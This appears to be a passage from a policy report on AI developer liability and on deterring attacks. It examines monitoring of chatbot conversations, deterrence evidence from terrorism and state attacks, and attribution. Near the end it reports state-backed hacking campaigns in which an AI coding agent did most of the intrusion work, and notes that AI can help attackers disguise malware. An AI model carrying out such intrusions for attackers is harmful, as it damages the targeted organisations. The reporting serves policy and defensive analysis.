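American federal law allows companies to warn the police about a danger to life but generally doesn't require them to. Since a 1976 court decision, California has required psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and British Columbia wants a court to impose a similar duty on OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) notes that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, but it is unclear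 how far this requirement covers private conversations with a chatbot.

A legal duty can lead companies to report many suspected crimes. American companies must report child abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains that several reports may concern one user, so the figure is not a count of offenders. The comparison with planned violence is also a little unfair, because software can match a known illegal image far more reliably than it can recognise a sincere plan to kill.

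### False alarms

Among 100 million users, the monitor in the earlier example flagged 90 of the 100 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Suppose trained staff now read every flagged conversation, clear 99% of the innocent users, and refer 80% of the plotters to the police.

- Plotters referred: 0.80 × 90 = 72
- Innocent people referred: 0.01 × 10,000 = 100
- Share of referrals that are real: 72 / 172 ≈ 42%

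Human review raises that share from under 1% to 42% and leaves 172 people, a number the police could reasonably investigate. But the reviewers also dismiss 18 real plotters, and the software misses another ten. The result depends heavily on how rare plotters are. If there were ten plotters instead of a hundred, the same staff would still refer 100 innocent people but only about seven plotters, so about 93% of the referrals would be mistakes.

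A mistaken referral may lead to a short conversation with a detective or to armed police at the door. A company can limit the damage by sending the police the whole exchange, so that they can tell whether the user was writing fiction or planning a murder. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

### The privacy objection

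People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they know that an employee may read those thoughts and call the police, some will stop confiding, and a few of them may miss a chatbot's advice to see a doctor when they need it. Software that searches everyone's conversations for bomb plots could also search them for political dissent, and some governments will ask companies that operate worldwide to use it that way.

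Defenders of monitoring can reply that the intrusion is narrow. OpenAI restricts which employees can see flagged conversations and reports only imminent, credible threats to the police. A bartender who heard a customer explain how he was going to bomb a clinic would also call the police, and hardly anyone would consider that spying. The comparison is a good defence of a high threshold with human review, but it is less apt for monitoring every conversation, since bartenders don't record all their customers.

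This argument gives weaker support to a broad legal duty to report. A company that faced a large fine for staying silent, and no penalty for a needless report, would send the police almost everything its software flagged. In the United States, a duty to search could also make the evidence unusable at trial, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches and courts may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as its agent. The law on child abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look. Congress could write a similar rule for planned massacres, but a company that disliked it could then escape the duty by monitoring less.

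## Does the threat of punishment stop ideologically driven attackers?

The threat of punishment probably stops few people who are already committed to an attack, and almost none who expect to die in it. A high chance of failure or early arrest seems to have more effect, though the attacker may choose another method. The threat of punishment works best at deterring the people an attacker depends on, such as those who lend him money or sell him chemicals. The evidence comes mostly from hijackings, bombings and shootings, so it is a poor guide to attacks that could kill thousands.

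### What deters ordinary criminals

In *Deterrence*, Nagin restates the main conclusion of his 2013 review of crime research, that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He relies partly on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial, people who owed court-ordered fines paid when they faced an imminent, short spell in jail. In California, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who risked at least 25 years in prison for a third serious conviction than among similar people who didn't. But longer federal sentences for felons who carried guns had no apparent effect on killings in Richmond, Virginia. The other two studies looked at teenagers who had just become old enough for the adult courts, and found no clear drop in offending. The young men in one of these studies knew the risk had grown, and put their chance of going to jail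 for stealing a car 5.2 percentage points higher than before.

Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters very little, and possibly nothing. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* also ranks the severity of punishment last, with certainty first and speed second. Nagin is less sure about speed, because someone who faces prison may prefer to get it over with.

The certainty of punishment matters so much partly because someone who is arrested can lose his job and his family's respect, whatever sentence a judge later imposes. This is a problem for deterring extremists, because an arrest may raise a member's standing in a militant group.

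### Becker's model and an attacker who expects to die

*Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) applies Becker's model of expected punishment, set out in *Crime and Punishment*, to terrorism. In the model, y is what the attacker gains, F is the penalty, p is the chance that he suffers it, and U is the value he puts on each outcome.

E(u) = p × U(y − F) + (1 − p) × U(y)

If he values every unit of gain and loss equally, this simplifies to y − pF, and he goes ahead when that is better than doing nothing. Suppose prison is a loss of 50 units for him.

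- A robber who gains 10 units stops once p exceeds 20%, because 0.20 × 50 = 10.
- A militant who values his cause at 500 units attacks even if punishment is certain, because 500 − 50 is still 450.
- For someone who expects to die, F is zero, so neither p nor the length of the sentence matters.
- For someone who wants a public trial, F may be negative. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, surrendered to the police and had written beforehand that arrest would begin the propaganda phase of his plan.

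These results assume that the attacker gets what he wants before anyone punishes him. If the police stop him first, he loses the gain as well. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, use a version of the model that allows for this. With s as the chance of success, an attack is worth trying when

s × benefits > (1 − s) × costs.

The militant in the example would attack if he had more than a 9% chance of success, since 50 / (500 + 50) ≈ 0.09. Doubling his sentence raises that threshold only to 17%. Very few safeguards could push his chances that low, but he might still drop a plan with a 10% chance of success for one with a 60% chance. The risk of failure therefore affects how he attacks more than whether he attacks. It also matters to someone who is ready to die, because an early arrest would leave him alive in prison with nothing achieved.

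### Hijackers

Hijacking provides the best data, because it was once common and the authorities recorded nearly every attempt. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes counted 124 hijackings of American airliners between 1968 and 1972, one in 1973 and ten over the next three years. Police caught 15% of the 1968 hijackers within a year, and 60% of the 1972 hijackers. They caught every hijacker within a year from January 1973, when airlines had to start searching all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons.

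To test the view that hijacking was simply a fad that had passed, Landes used hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. He estimated that halving the foreign total for the peak years would have meant 15–19% fewer American hijackings, while raising the chance of capture from its average of 45% to 80% would have meant 55–63% fewer. He also estimated that, without the searches and the higher risk of capture, there would have been another 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976. In an earlier draft, he put the cost of screening at between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it prevented.

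Most of these hijackers were not trying to kill anyone. Until 1972 they mainly wanted to get to Cuba, while others wanted a ransom. Those who wanted a ransom had good reason to fear prison, because they hoped to spend the money. After a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted out of an airliner with $200,000 in 1971, seventeen people tried to do the same, and all failed.

Dugan and colleagues studied terrorist hijackers separately from other hijackers. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003, and had enough detail to analyse 826 of them, all before 1986. They counted 123 as terrorism because the hijackers made political, religious or social demands. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each new policy changed the rate of further attempts. Several measures came into force in early 1973, including metal detectors, police at checkpoints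 and an agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers. Afterwards the rate of non-terrorist attempts fell by about 63%, but the researchers concluded that the policies had no effect on terrorists.

The study's figures don't really support such a firm conclusion. The estimated fall in terrorist hijackings was about 47%, but there were so few cases that the plausible range ran from a fall of roughly three-quarters to a rise of 17%. The study itself describes the difference between the two groups as only weak support for its hypothesis. Metal detectors may have deterred terrorists almost as well as other hijackers, or not at all. The study also shows how hard it is to define success for terrorists. Under the official American definition, the attacks of 11 September 2001 were failures, because successful hijackers had to reach their destination and avoid immediate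 death or arrest.

### Switching to another kind of attack

Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased, according to Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), which used quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found terrorists replaced hijackings with other complicated operations roughly one for one.

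How much substitution matters depends on how deadly the replacement is. Suppose safeguards on AI models lead a man to give up on a pathogen and drive a truck into a crowd instead. If the pathogen had a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and the truck has an 80% chance of killing 20, the switch reduces the expected deaths from 1,000 to 16. Substitution is a serious objection to metal detectors, since a kidnapping can be as bad as a hijacking, but a much weaker objection to measures that keep people away from the worst weapons.

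### When punishment makes things worse

Harsh punishment can also provoke more attacks, an effect researchers call backlash. In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six British measures against republican militants between 1969 and 1992. The risk rose after three of the measures and fell after only one. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, that one was Operation Motorman, a military surge of more than 30,000 troops.

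The three measures that backfired were the internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, the killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar, and a policy that treated jailed militants as ordinary criminals while giving local police more responsibility for security. The last policy is the closest of the three to prosecuting an AI-assisted attacker. Prisoners resisted it for years, and ten died on hunger strike in 1981. Operation Motorman may have worked for a reason other than deterrence, since a heavy troop presence makes a bombing harder to carry out as well as easier to punish.

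Dugan and Chenoweth studied both repressive and conciliatory actions by the Israeli government. They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004 for these actions, and research assistants then checked the results. The final list of 6,070 actions, most of them towards Palestinians, ranged from peace agreements to lethal raids. Dugan and Chenoweth compared the number of Palestinian attacks each month, 1,208 in all, with the government's actions the month before. Repressive actions never led to fewer attacks, and during the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, they led to more. Conciliatory actions, such as lifting a curfew, generally reduced attacks, but in the earlier years only when there were quite a lot of them in a month.

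Other researchers have since disputed these results. According to *Examining the state repression-terrorism nexus* (Hsu and McDowall, 2020), Bejan and Parkin reanalysed the same data in 2015, allowing for the way attacks and government actions influence each other. They found instead that repression reduced attacks and conciliation had no effect. Hsu and McDowall also allowed for this mutual influence, but still found that repression increased attacks. *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence* (Alimi and Maney, 2022) used declassified security records for the First Intifada, because governments tend to publicise their concessions and hide their repression. It found no support for the claim that conciliation helps.

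Competent researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data, so neither conclusion deserves much confidence. "Repression" also included both arrests and measures such as curfews and missile strikes, which hurt people who had done nothing. Those measures may provoke a backlash that a fair trial would not. Dugan and Chenoweth cite a study that found evidence of this. Suicide attacks fell when Israel demolished the homes of suicide attackers' families, but rose sharply when it demolished homes for other reasons. The fall in attacks suggests that even someone who expects to die may fear for his family. A democratic state can't make much use of that fear, because punishing relatives for a crime they did not commit is unjust and generally illegal.

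Reviews of the whole field support equally cautious conclusions. Public Safety Canada's summary of one systematic review reports almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism, and some signs that certain measures increase terrorism. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates airport screening as "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings. A literature summary by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found very little analysis of how violent groups react to threats.

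### Why mass-casualty attacks are different

These studies depend on data from hundreds of attacks. Suppose attacks that kill thousands of people would happen once a decade on average, and a new law halves that rate. The chance of seeing none in twenty years would be about 14% without the law and 37% with it. Seeing no attacks in that time, or only one, would therefore be weak evidence about whether the law had worked.

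The attackers' motives may also differ. Most hijackers wanted concessions from a government, so they needed live hostages and somebody to bargain with. The Irish and Palestinian groups relied on sympathetic communities for money and recruits, and could lose that support by killing too many people. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, out of apocalyptic belief or hatred of humanity, has neither reason for restraint. But such an attack is also far more difficult than a hijacking, with many more opportunities to fail or attract attention.

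### Leaders, funders and helpers

Many experts have concluded that deterrence has little to offer against terrorism. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) argues the opposite. The skeptical sources it quotes include the political scientist Richard Betts, the Bush administration's National Security Strategy, and a RAND study that called deterrence "both too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism.

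That study, *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), is more hopeful than the quotation suggests. Davis and Jenkins argue that treating al-Qaeda as a single actor that either can or can't be deterred is a mistake, because people in the network have very different things to lose. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, similarly argues that groups depend on people to recruit, train, arm and pay their members, and that governments can threaten those people.

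Terrorist leaders are hard to frighten with prison, but they worry about wasting people and losing control. Davis and Jenkins found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk and find dying in a failed mission much less appealing than dying in a spectacular success. Leaders may also have political aims that a government can threaten. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the southern Philippines, where the Moro Islamic Liberation Front wanted self-rule. They argue that such a group can be deterred from helping al-Qaeda's allies because helping them would put its own cause at risk.

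For biological weapons, Davis and Jenkins suggest a threat that nobody would need to carry out. If people in the Middle East understood that smallpox released in the United States would soon spread to their own countries, al-Qaeda's supporters might oppose such an attack. This could deter a movement that has a population to protect, but not one that welcomes the end of the world.

Funders are easier to deter than leaders. Davis and Jenkins describe wealthy men who secretly fund al-Qaeda and would lose their comfortable lifestyles if anyone exposed them. Commercial suppliers usually have no commitment to the cause and even more to lose, as Lafarge's $780 million penalty shows. Technical helpers vary more. A chemist who joins out of conviction may be as determined as the leader, but one who helps for money or as a favour to a friend has a career and a family to think about. The threat of a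 long sentence also gives him a strong reason to go to the police before the others do.

A lone attacker needs no one's approval, has no followers to lose, and often expects to die. The men who bombed Las Vegas and Palm Springs in 2025 after consulting chatbots both died in their attacks.

### When a model replaces the helpers

AI could make punishment less effective by doing the work of the people whom it deters best. Suppose a plot needs five helpers, and each has a 15% chance of exposing it, by informing the police or by making a mistake they notice. If these chances are independent:

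- With five human helpers, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%.
- If a model that nobody monitors replaces three of them, it is 1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%.

A chemist may refuse to help an attacker for fear of losing a career or going to prison. An AI model can't be punished in these ways, so when it replaces the chemist, deterrence has to rely on pressure on the developer instead.

Replacing people with a model doesn't always help the plotter, however. In the earlier example of a monitored chatbot, the company reported 72 of every 100 plotters to the police. If the plotter here used that service, the chance of exposure would rise to 1 − (0.85² × 0.28) ≈ 80%, which is higher than with five human helpers. The 72% is an assumption, and careful plotters would reveal less to a chatbot than careless plotters would. But using a hosted model can carry a higher risk of being reported than confiding in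 a friend. If the plotter runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the conversations or can report them.

AI is also better at replacing advisers than suppliers, because an attacker who learns from a model what to buy still needs someone to sell it. Threatening sellers of dangerous materials with punishment could therefore become more useful to police and regulators as advice becomes easier to find.

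### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, had resources that a lone attacker lacks, including money, land and trained scientists. Its members murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989. In June 1994 they released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected a local resident whose own wife was among the victims. Japan had the death penalty throughout, but for more than five years Aum's leaders had good reason to think nobody would catch them.

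On 1 January 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the group's compound. Alarmed, Aum's leaders destroyed most of their stock and dismantled their production equipment. In March they learned that the police were about to raid them. They hurriedly made a small, impure batch, and on 20 March five members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The group apparently hoped to distract the police, who raided it anyway two days later.

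Fear of capture had opposite effects in January and March. In January the leaders could still hope to escape punishment by destroying the evidence. By March they expected arrest for murders that already carried the death penalty, so another attack would add almost nothing to their punishment and might delay it. More certain punishment deters people only if holding back would leave them better off. A government that closes in on a group with a dangerous weapon therefore needs to move quickly or offer members something in return for surrendering the weapon.

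Aum's scientists also fit poorly with the idea that technical helpers are easy to deter. They had given up promising careers to join, they lived among fellow believers, and the group imprisoned or killed some of the people who tried to leave. Few outsiders knew enough to inform on them. Japan hanged Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018, twenty-three years after the subway attack, but technical failure probably saved more lives than the criminal law did. The group's attempts to use biological weapons caused no known casualties, and the subway sarin was far weaker than it might have been. A capable AI model might have helped with both problems.

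### The anthrax letters

Whoever posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators in the autumn of 2001 clearly wanted to avoid capture. The letters to the senators carried a false return address, and the notes inside made them look like the work of Islamist terrorists. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory in Maryland, and suggested that he had wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on for years. Ivins killed himself, so no court tested the evidence, and in 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the science alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from.

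If the FBI was right, Ivins was close to the kind of person the threat of arrest should deter. He had a family, a respected job and no wish to become a martyr. The threat failed, most likely because he did not expect to be caught, and he went uncaught for nearly seven years. Investigators focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for much of that time, and the government later gave Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The letters stopped after October 2001, but nobody knows whether fear of the investigation was the reason.

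Ivins apparently had no accomplice who could have informed on him. He didn't need one, because he had the expertise and worked in a laboratory that held the bacteria. AI could give a novice some of that expertise and let him work without an accomplice, but he would still have to get the bacteria and access to a laboratory from other people, who could refuse him or call the police.

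## Can states be deterred from catastrophic attacks that use AI?

Threats probably help keep states from launching catastrophic attacks on countries that can hit back hard, and AI doesn't obviously change that. The same threats have done little to stop states from spying on other countries or disrupting their computers. A state has far more to lose than a lone poisoner, and an AI model's advice is probably less useful to it because it already has laboratories and scientists.

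### What a government has to lose

An enemy can threaten a state's territory, armed forces, foreign trade and money in foreign banks, as well as its leaders' hold on power, which they usually want to keep. The man in the poisoning case, by contrast, has little to lose except his freedom.

Courts, however, can rarely hold states liable. Under sovereign immunity, one country's courts generally won't hear claims against another country. Foreign police also can't arrest intelligence officers who stay at home. Governments can also act through proxies. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes a range of such arrangements, from hackers who carry out specific missions to criminal groups whose work a government merely tolerates. In 2017, for example, American prosecutors alleged that two Russian intelligence officers had used two criminals to break into Yahoo.

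Becker's approach to punishment can be adapted to states. Let G be what a government gains from an attack, a the chance that the victim works out who did it, r the chance that the victim then retaliates, and C the cost of that retaliation. The attack isn't worth launching when

a × r × C > G.

Suppose the same scale measures gains and costs:

- A mass-casualty attack gains the government 100, and retaliation would cost it 10,000. If a is 0.3 and r is 0.5, the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 1,500, so the government holds back.
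- Stealing aircraft designs gains it 20, and the likely response is sanctions that cost it 10. Even if a is 0.9 and r is 0.8, the expected cost is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2, so it goes ahead.

Poor attribution can therefore be enough to deter a massacre, even though theft may continue when attribution is excellent. But this assumes that a state's leaders will be safe if they don't attack. A regime on the verge of defeat may have as little to lose as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders had in March 1995.

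### Retaliation, sanctions and indictments

Military retaliation has a mixed record. In April 1986, American aircraft bombed Tripoli and Benghazi nine days after an attack on a Berlin nightclub killed two American soldiers. Schwartz, who took part in the later negotiations with Libya as a State Department lawyer, concludes in *Dealing with a "Rogue State"* that the raids failed to deter Libya from further terrorism and may have provoked the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. A limited raid may make a regime want revenge without threatening its survival.

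Sanctions are the usual response to state hacking. Rusinova and Martynova (2023), in *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, counted at least 20 episodes of such sanctions between 2015 and 2022 and found no visible change in the number or intensity of attacks. Most of these sanctions froze assets or banned travel, which has little effect on an officer with no foreign bank account. In April 2018, the United States sanctioned wealthier people, including the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska, who later claimed to have lost more than $7.5 billion, about 81% of his wealth. Russian hacking did not noticeably decline. The oligarchs may have had less influence over the Kremlin than US officials assumed.

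A taskforce convened in September 2025 by RUSI, a British defence think tank, was somewhat more positive about sanctions. Its members thought sanctions had made it much harder for North Korean hackers to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash, and had cut some Iranian hackers off from Western technology. They saw less effect on Russian intelligence officers, who sometimes win praise at home for being sanctioned. The European Union has imposed cyber sanctions on only 17 people and four organisations since 2019, partly because all 27 member states must agree.

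An indictment names individuals, and prosecutors must be ready to prove their case in public. Hinck and Maurer found 24 American cases since 2014 against 93 people with known or suspected links to foreign states. Police had arrested 6% of them. If every arrest led to ten years in prison, the expected sentence would be 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 years, or about seven months, even for hackers whom prosecutors had already identified. The arrested hackers whom Hinck and Maurer describe were outsiders, such as a freelance criminal living in Canada, rather than serving officers. Indictments may therefore work better on proxies, who might want to travel or work abroad.

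The best evidence that charges can influence a government comes from China. In May 2014, the United States charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets. In September 2015, after Washington had also threatened sanctions, the two countries agreed not to hack for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports that breaches by suspected China-based groups began to decline in mid-2014. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that breaches fell by 90% in two years, with the steepest drop just before the agreement. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) reports that FireEye thought the agreement itself had only a small effect.

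The timing fits the indictment fairly well, but FireEye also pointed to President Xi's military reforms, which brought hacking under tighter central control. Some groups may just have become harder to detect. In any case, the improvement didn't last. By early 2018, researchers were reporting more thefts of trade secrets, and some thought the work had moved from the army to China's Ministry of State Security.

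### The Lockerbie settlement

Victims of a state attack can sometimes sue the state. In 1996, Congress created an exception to sovereign immunity for states the US government designates as sponsors of terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exception covers acts such as aircraft sabotage, hostage-taking and extrajudicial killing. The current text, published on govinfo as *Terrorism exception to the jurisdictional immunity of a foreign state*, allows claims for personal injury or death, so it wouldn't help a company that lost only money in a cyberattack. Iran and North Korea are on the list of sponsors, but Russia and China are not. A 2016 law lets victims sue any state over a terrorist attack on American soil, though not over an act of war.

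Winning a judgment against a foreign state is often easier than collecting the money. The parents of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died after North Korea imprisoned him, won a judgment of about $500 million in 2018 and have recovered only a tiny part of it.

Libya did face consequences for the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, which killed 270 people over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988. Nearly three years later, the United States and Britain charged two Libyans. The two governments demanded that Libya hand the men over, accept responsibility, compensate the families, help the investigation and renounce terrorism. The UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992 and froze some of its assets in 1993. Libya surrendered the suspects in 1999, and a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one and acquitted the other in 2001.

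The families' lawyers had meanwhile sued Libya in the United States. In October 2002, they agreed on payments for each victim in three stages:

- $4 million when the UN lifted its sanctions
- $4 million when the United States lifted its main economic sanctions
- $2 million when the United States took Libya off its list of sponsors of terrorism

At $10 million for each of the 270 Lockerbie victims, the settlement would total $2.7 billion, all of it conditional on Libya getting something in return. A commentator at FindLaw doubted that Libya feared American courts and thought it was really trying to influence the State Department. Libya had some reason not to fear the courts, since FindLaw's *Libya, Lockerbie and the Long Delayed Settlement* notes that the president could ask a court to set aside the families' claims for reasons of national security. The sanctions gave Libya a reason to pay,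 though the lawsuits helped set the amount.

The last payment took the longest. The deadline for the final $2 million passed before the United States removed Libya from the list in 2006, and Libya was still withholding the money in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Washington settles American suits against Libya*. The two governments then agreed on a $1.8 billion fund for victims on both sides. The fund set aside $300 million for Libyans harmed by the 1986 air strikes, CBS News reported. In return, President George W. Bush restored Libya's immunity and ended the pending cases.

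A state that expected to pay $2.7 billion fifteen years after an attack might not be deterred. The sanctions may have deterred Libya more than the damages did. Schwartz notes that reports of Libyan involvement in terrorism fell noticeably after the Security Council acted. But Libya had also just lost the support of the Soviet Union, so the sanctions may not fully explain the decline.

### Working out who did it

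Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. After a cyberattack, investigators compare the software with software used in earlier attacks and trace the servers and payments behind the attack. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or reports from informants. After a biological attack, scientists can compare the pathogen's genome with known strains and map where the victims were infected, and detectives can check laboratory records.

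| Attack | Public accusation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Pan Am 103, December 1988** | US and Britain charge two Libyans | Nearly 3 years |
| **Anthrax letters, autumn 2001** | FBI names an American scientist | Nearly 7 years |
| **Sony Pictures hack, November 2014** | FBI blames North Korea | About 4 weeks |
| **WannaCry, May 2017** | US blames North Korea | 7 months |
| **NotPetya, June 2017** | Britain and the US blame Russia | Nearly 8 months |
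| **Salisbury poisoning, March 2018** | Britain blames Russia | 8 days |

These dates show when governments publicly named the attacker, which may be long after they knew who was responsible. *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (Kuehn, 2023) describes public attribution as a strategic choice, because a government may prefer to stay silent to protect its sources or avoid a quarrel. Delay also leaves a government with fewer ways to respond. Schwartz writes that a claim of self-defence over Lockerbie would have met scepticism three years after the bombing.

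A pathogen is harder to trace than a bomb because people may fall ill weeks after its release, in several countries at once. Investigators might first have to show that the outbreak wasn't natural. Scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

AI could help investigators by searching logs and comparing malware faster than people can. It can also look in engineered DNA for habits that point to a particular laboratory. In a public competition that began in 2020, the best models picked the right laboratory from more than a thousand about four times in five. But the models were trained on DNA that those laboratories had shared openly, and a secret weapons programme would not contribute samples.

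AI could also help attackers hide their identity. A model can rewrite software or messages so that they no longer resemble a group's earlier work, or so that they resemble someone else's. The skill an attack required is also becoming weaker evidence of who carried it out. Investigators have often suspected a state because few others could have managed the attack. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes how AI has eroded that advantage.

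### Weapons the Soviet Union promised not to build

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and signed it in 1972. It then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

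The United States voiced its suspicions within a year, but the convention had no inspectors, and complaints went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

The treaty failed to deter the Soviet Union from building the weapons, because Soviet leaders expected neither discovery nor punishment. But as far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used them to attack the West. Fear of nuclear retaliation is a likely reason, though Soviet leaders may also have had no occasion to use them. If AI let a few scientists do the work of many, a secret programme could be harder to detect, since fewer people could defect and expose it.

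### Attacks that states did carry out

States have used chemical weapons on a large scale against people who could not retaliate. Iraqi forces killed several thousand Kurds at Halabja in 1988. In 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under that threat, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of its stockpile. But in 2017 its air force used sarin again and killed more than 80 people.

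In the Salisbury case of March 2018, Russian military intelligence officers tried to assassinate Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a nerve agent. He and his daughter were poisoned but survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A public inquiry heard that the bottle held enough to kill thousands of people.

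Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and Britain charged the officers, who remained in Russia. Hinck and Maurer point out that Russia responded to the accusations by hacking the organisation investigating the poison. In 2020, someone used a similar nerve agent on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Western governments again blamed Russia. The expulsions evidently did not end the use of this kind of weapon, even if they made the consequences of using it worse.

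Two computer attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but did roughly $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies elsewhere. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian officers over NotPetya in 2020, but North Korea and Russia kept hacking. Much of the damage was probably unintended, and a threat of retaliation can't easily deter harm that a government doesn't expect to cause. It can only make the government more careful, and that care matters more as states hand their operations to AI agents.

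Hurel and Mott (2025) observe in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* that no state has yet caused a catastrophic nationwide cyberattack, but they consider it unclear whether deterrence has reduced the steady stream of smaller attacks. Some of these attacks give the attacker footholds in power, transport or communications networks that could enable sabotage later. A government that leaves a foothold unused may fear retaliation, or it may be saving the foothold for a war. In the second case, deterrence could fail when the damage would be greatest.

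### How states already use AI

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that used the company's Claude Code tool. Anthropic attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations.

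Reports of this kind became common in 2026. In September, Anthropic described a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covered similar findings from Google the same week. In early November, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reported that state-backed hackers were working faster and at larger scale.

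Google Threat Intelligence Group published the latest major update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), on 16 November. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers now use AI to spread through networks, analyse what they steal and pose as recruiters.

Nearly all the state misuse that AI companies have reported is espionage or theft, which deterrence was already failing to stop. AI makes such operations cheaper, so states can run more of them, and each one carries some risk of doing more damage than intended. But the companies mostly see misuse of their own services, so a government that runs a model on its own computers would seldom appear in their reports.

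### What developer liability adds

If a state uses an ordinary account, a court would ask what the developer should have noticed and stopped, much as it would for any other user. Anthropic's detection of the 2025 campaign suggests that monitoring can catch even a state-backed group. A developer that ignored a government warning about particular accounts would have a weak defense.

RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states would probably require government help. But theft by a state doesn't excuse poor security. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax, which had failed to fix a known flaw. The company agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, and the United States later charged four Chinese army officers with the theft.

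Suppose a stolen model would lead to $10 billion of damage, and a security system that costs $50 million a year has these effects:

- It cuts the yearly chance of theft by criminals from 1% to 0.1%, which saves 0.009 × $10 billion = $90 million.
- It cuts the yearly chance of theft by a foreign state from 2% to 1.9%, which saves 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million.

A developer that goes without the system is negligent, because the system would save $100 million. But if a foreign state then steals the model, the victims must show that the system would probably have prevented that theft. The chance that it would have is only 0.1 / 2 = 5%, so they would lose. Liability therefore gives developers a good reason to guard against criminals and weaker states, but much less reason to prepare for the strongest states, which may also have capable models of their own. A security standard set by regulators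 would do more than liability to address the threat from those states.

Insurance may fail in the same cases. NotPetya damaged about 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on civilian companies. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

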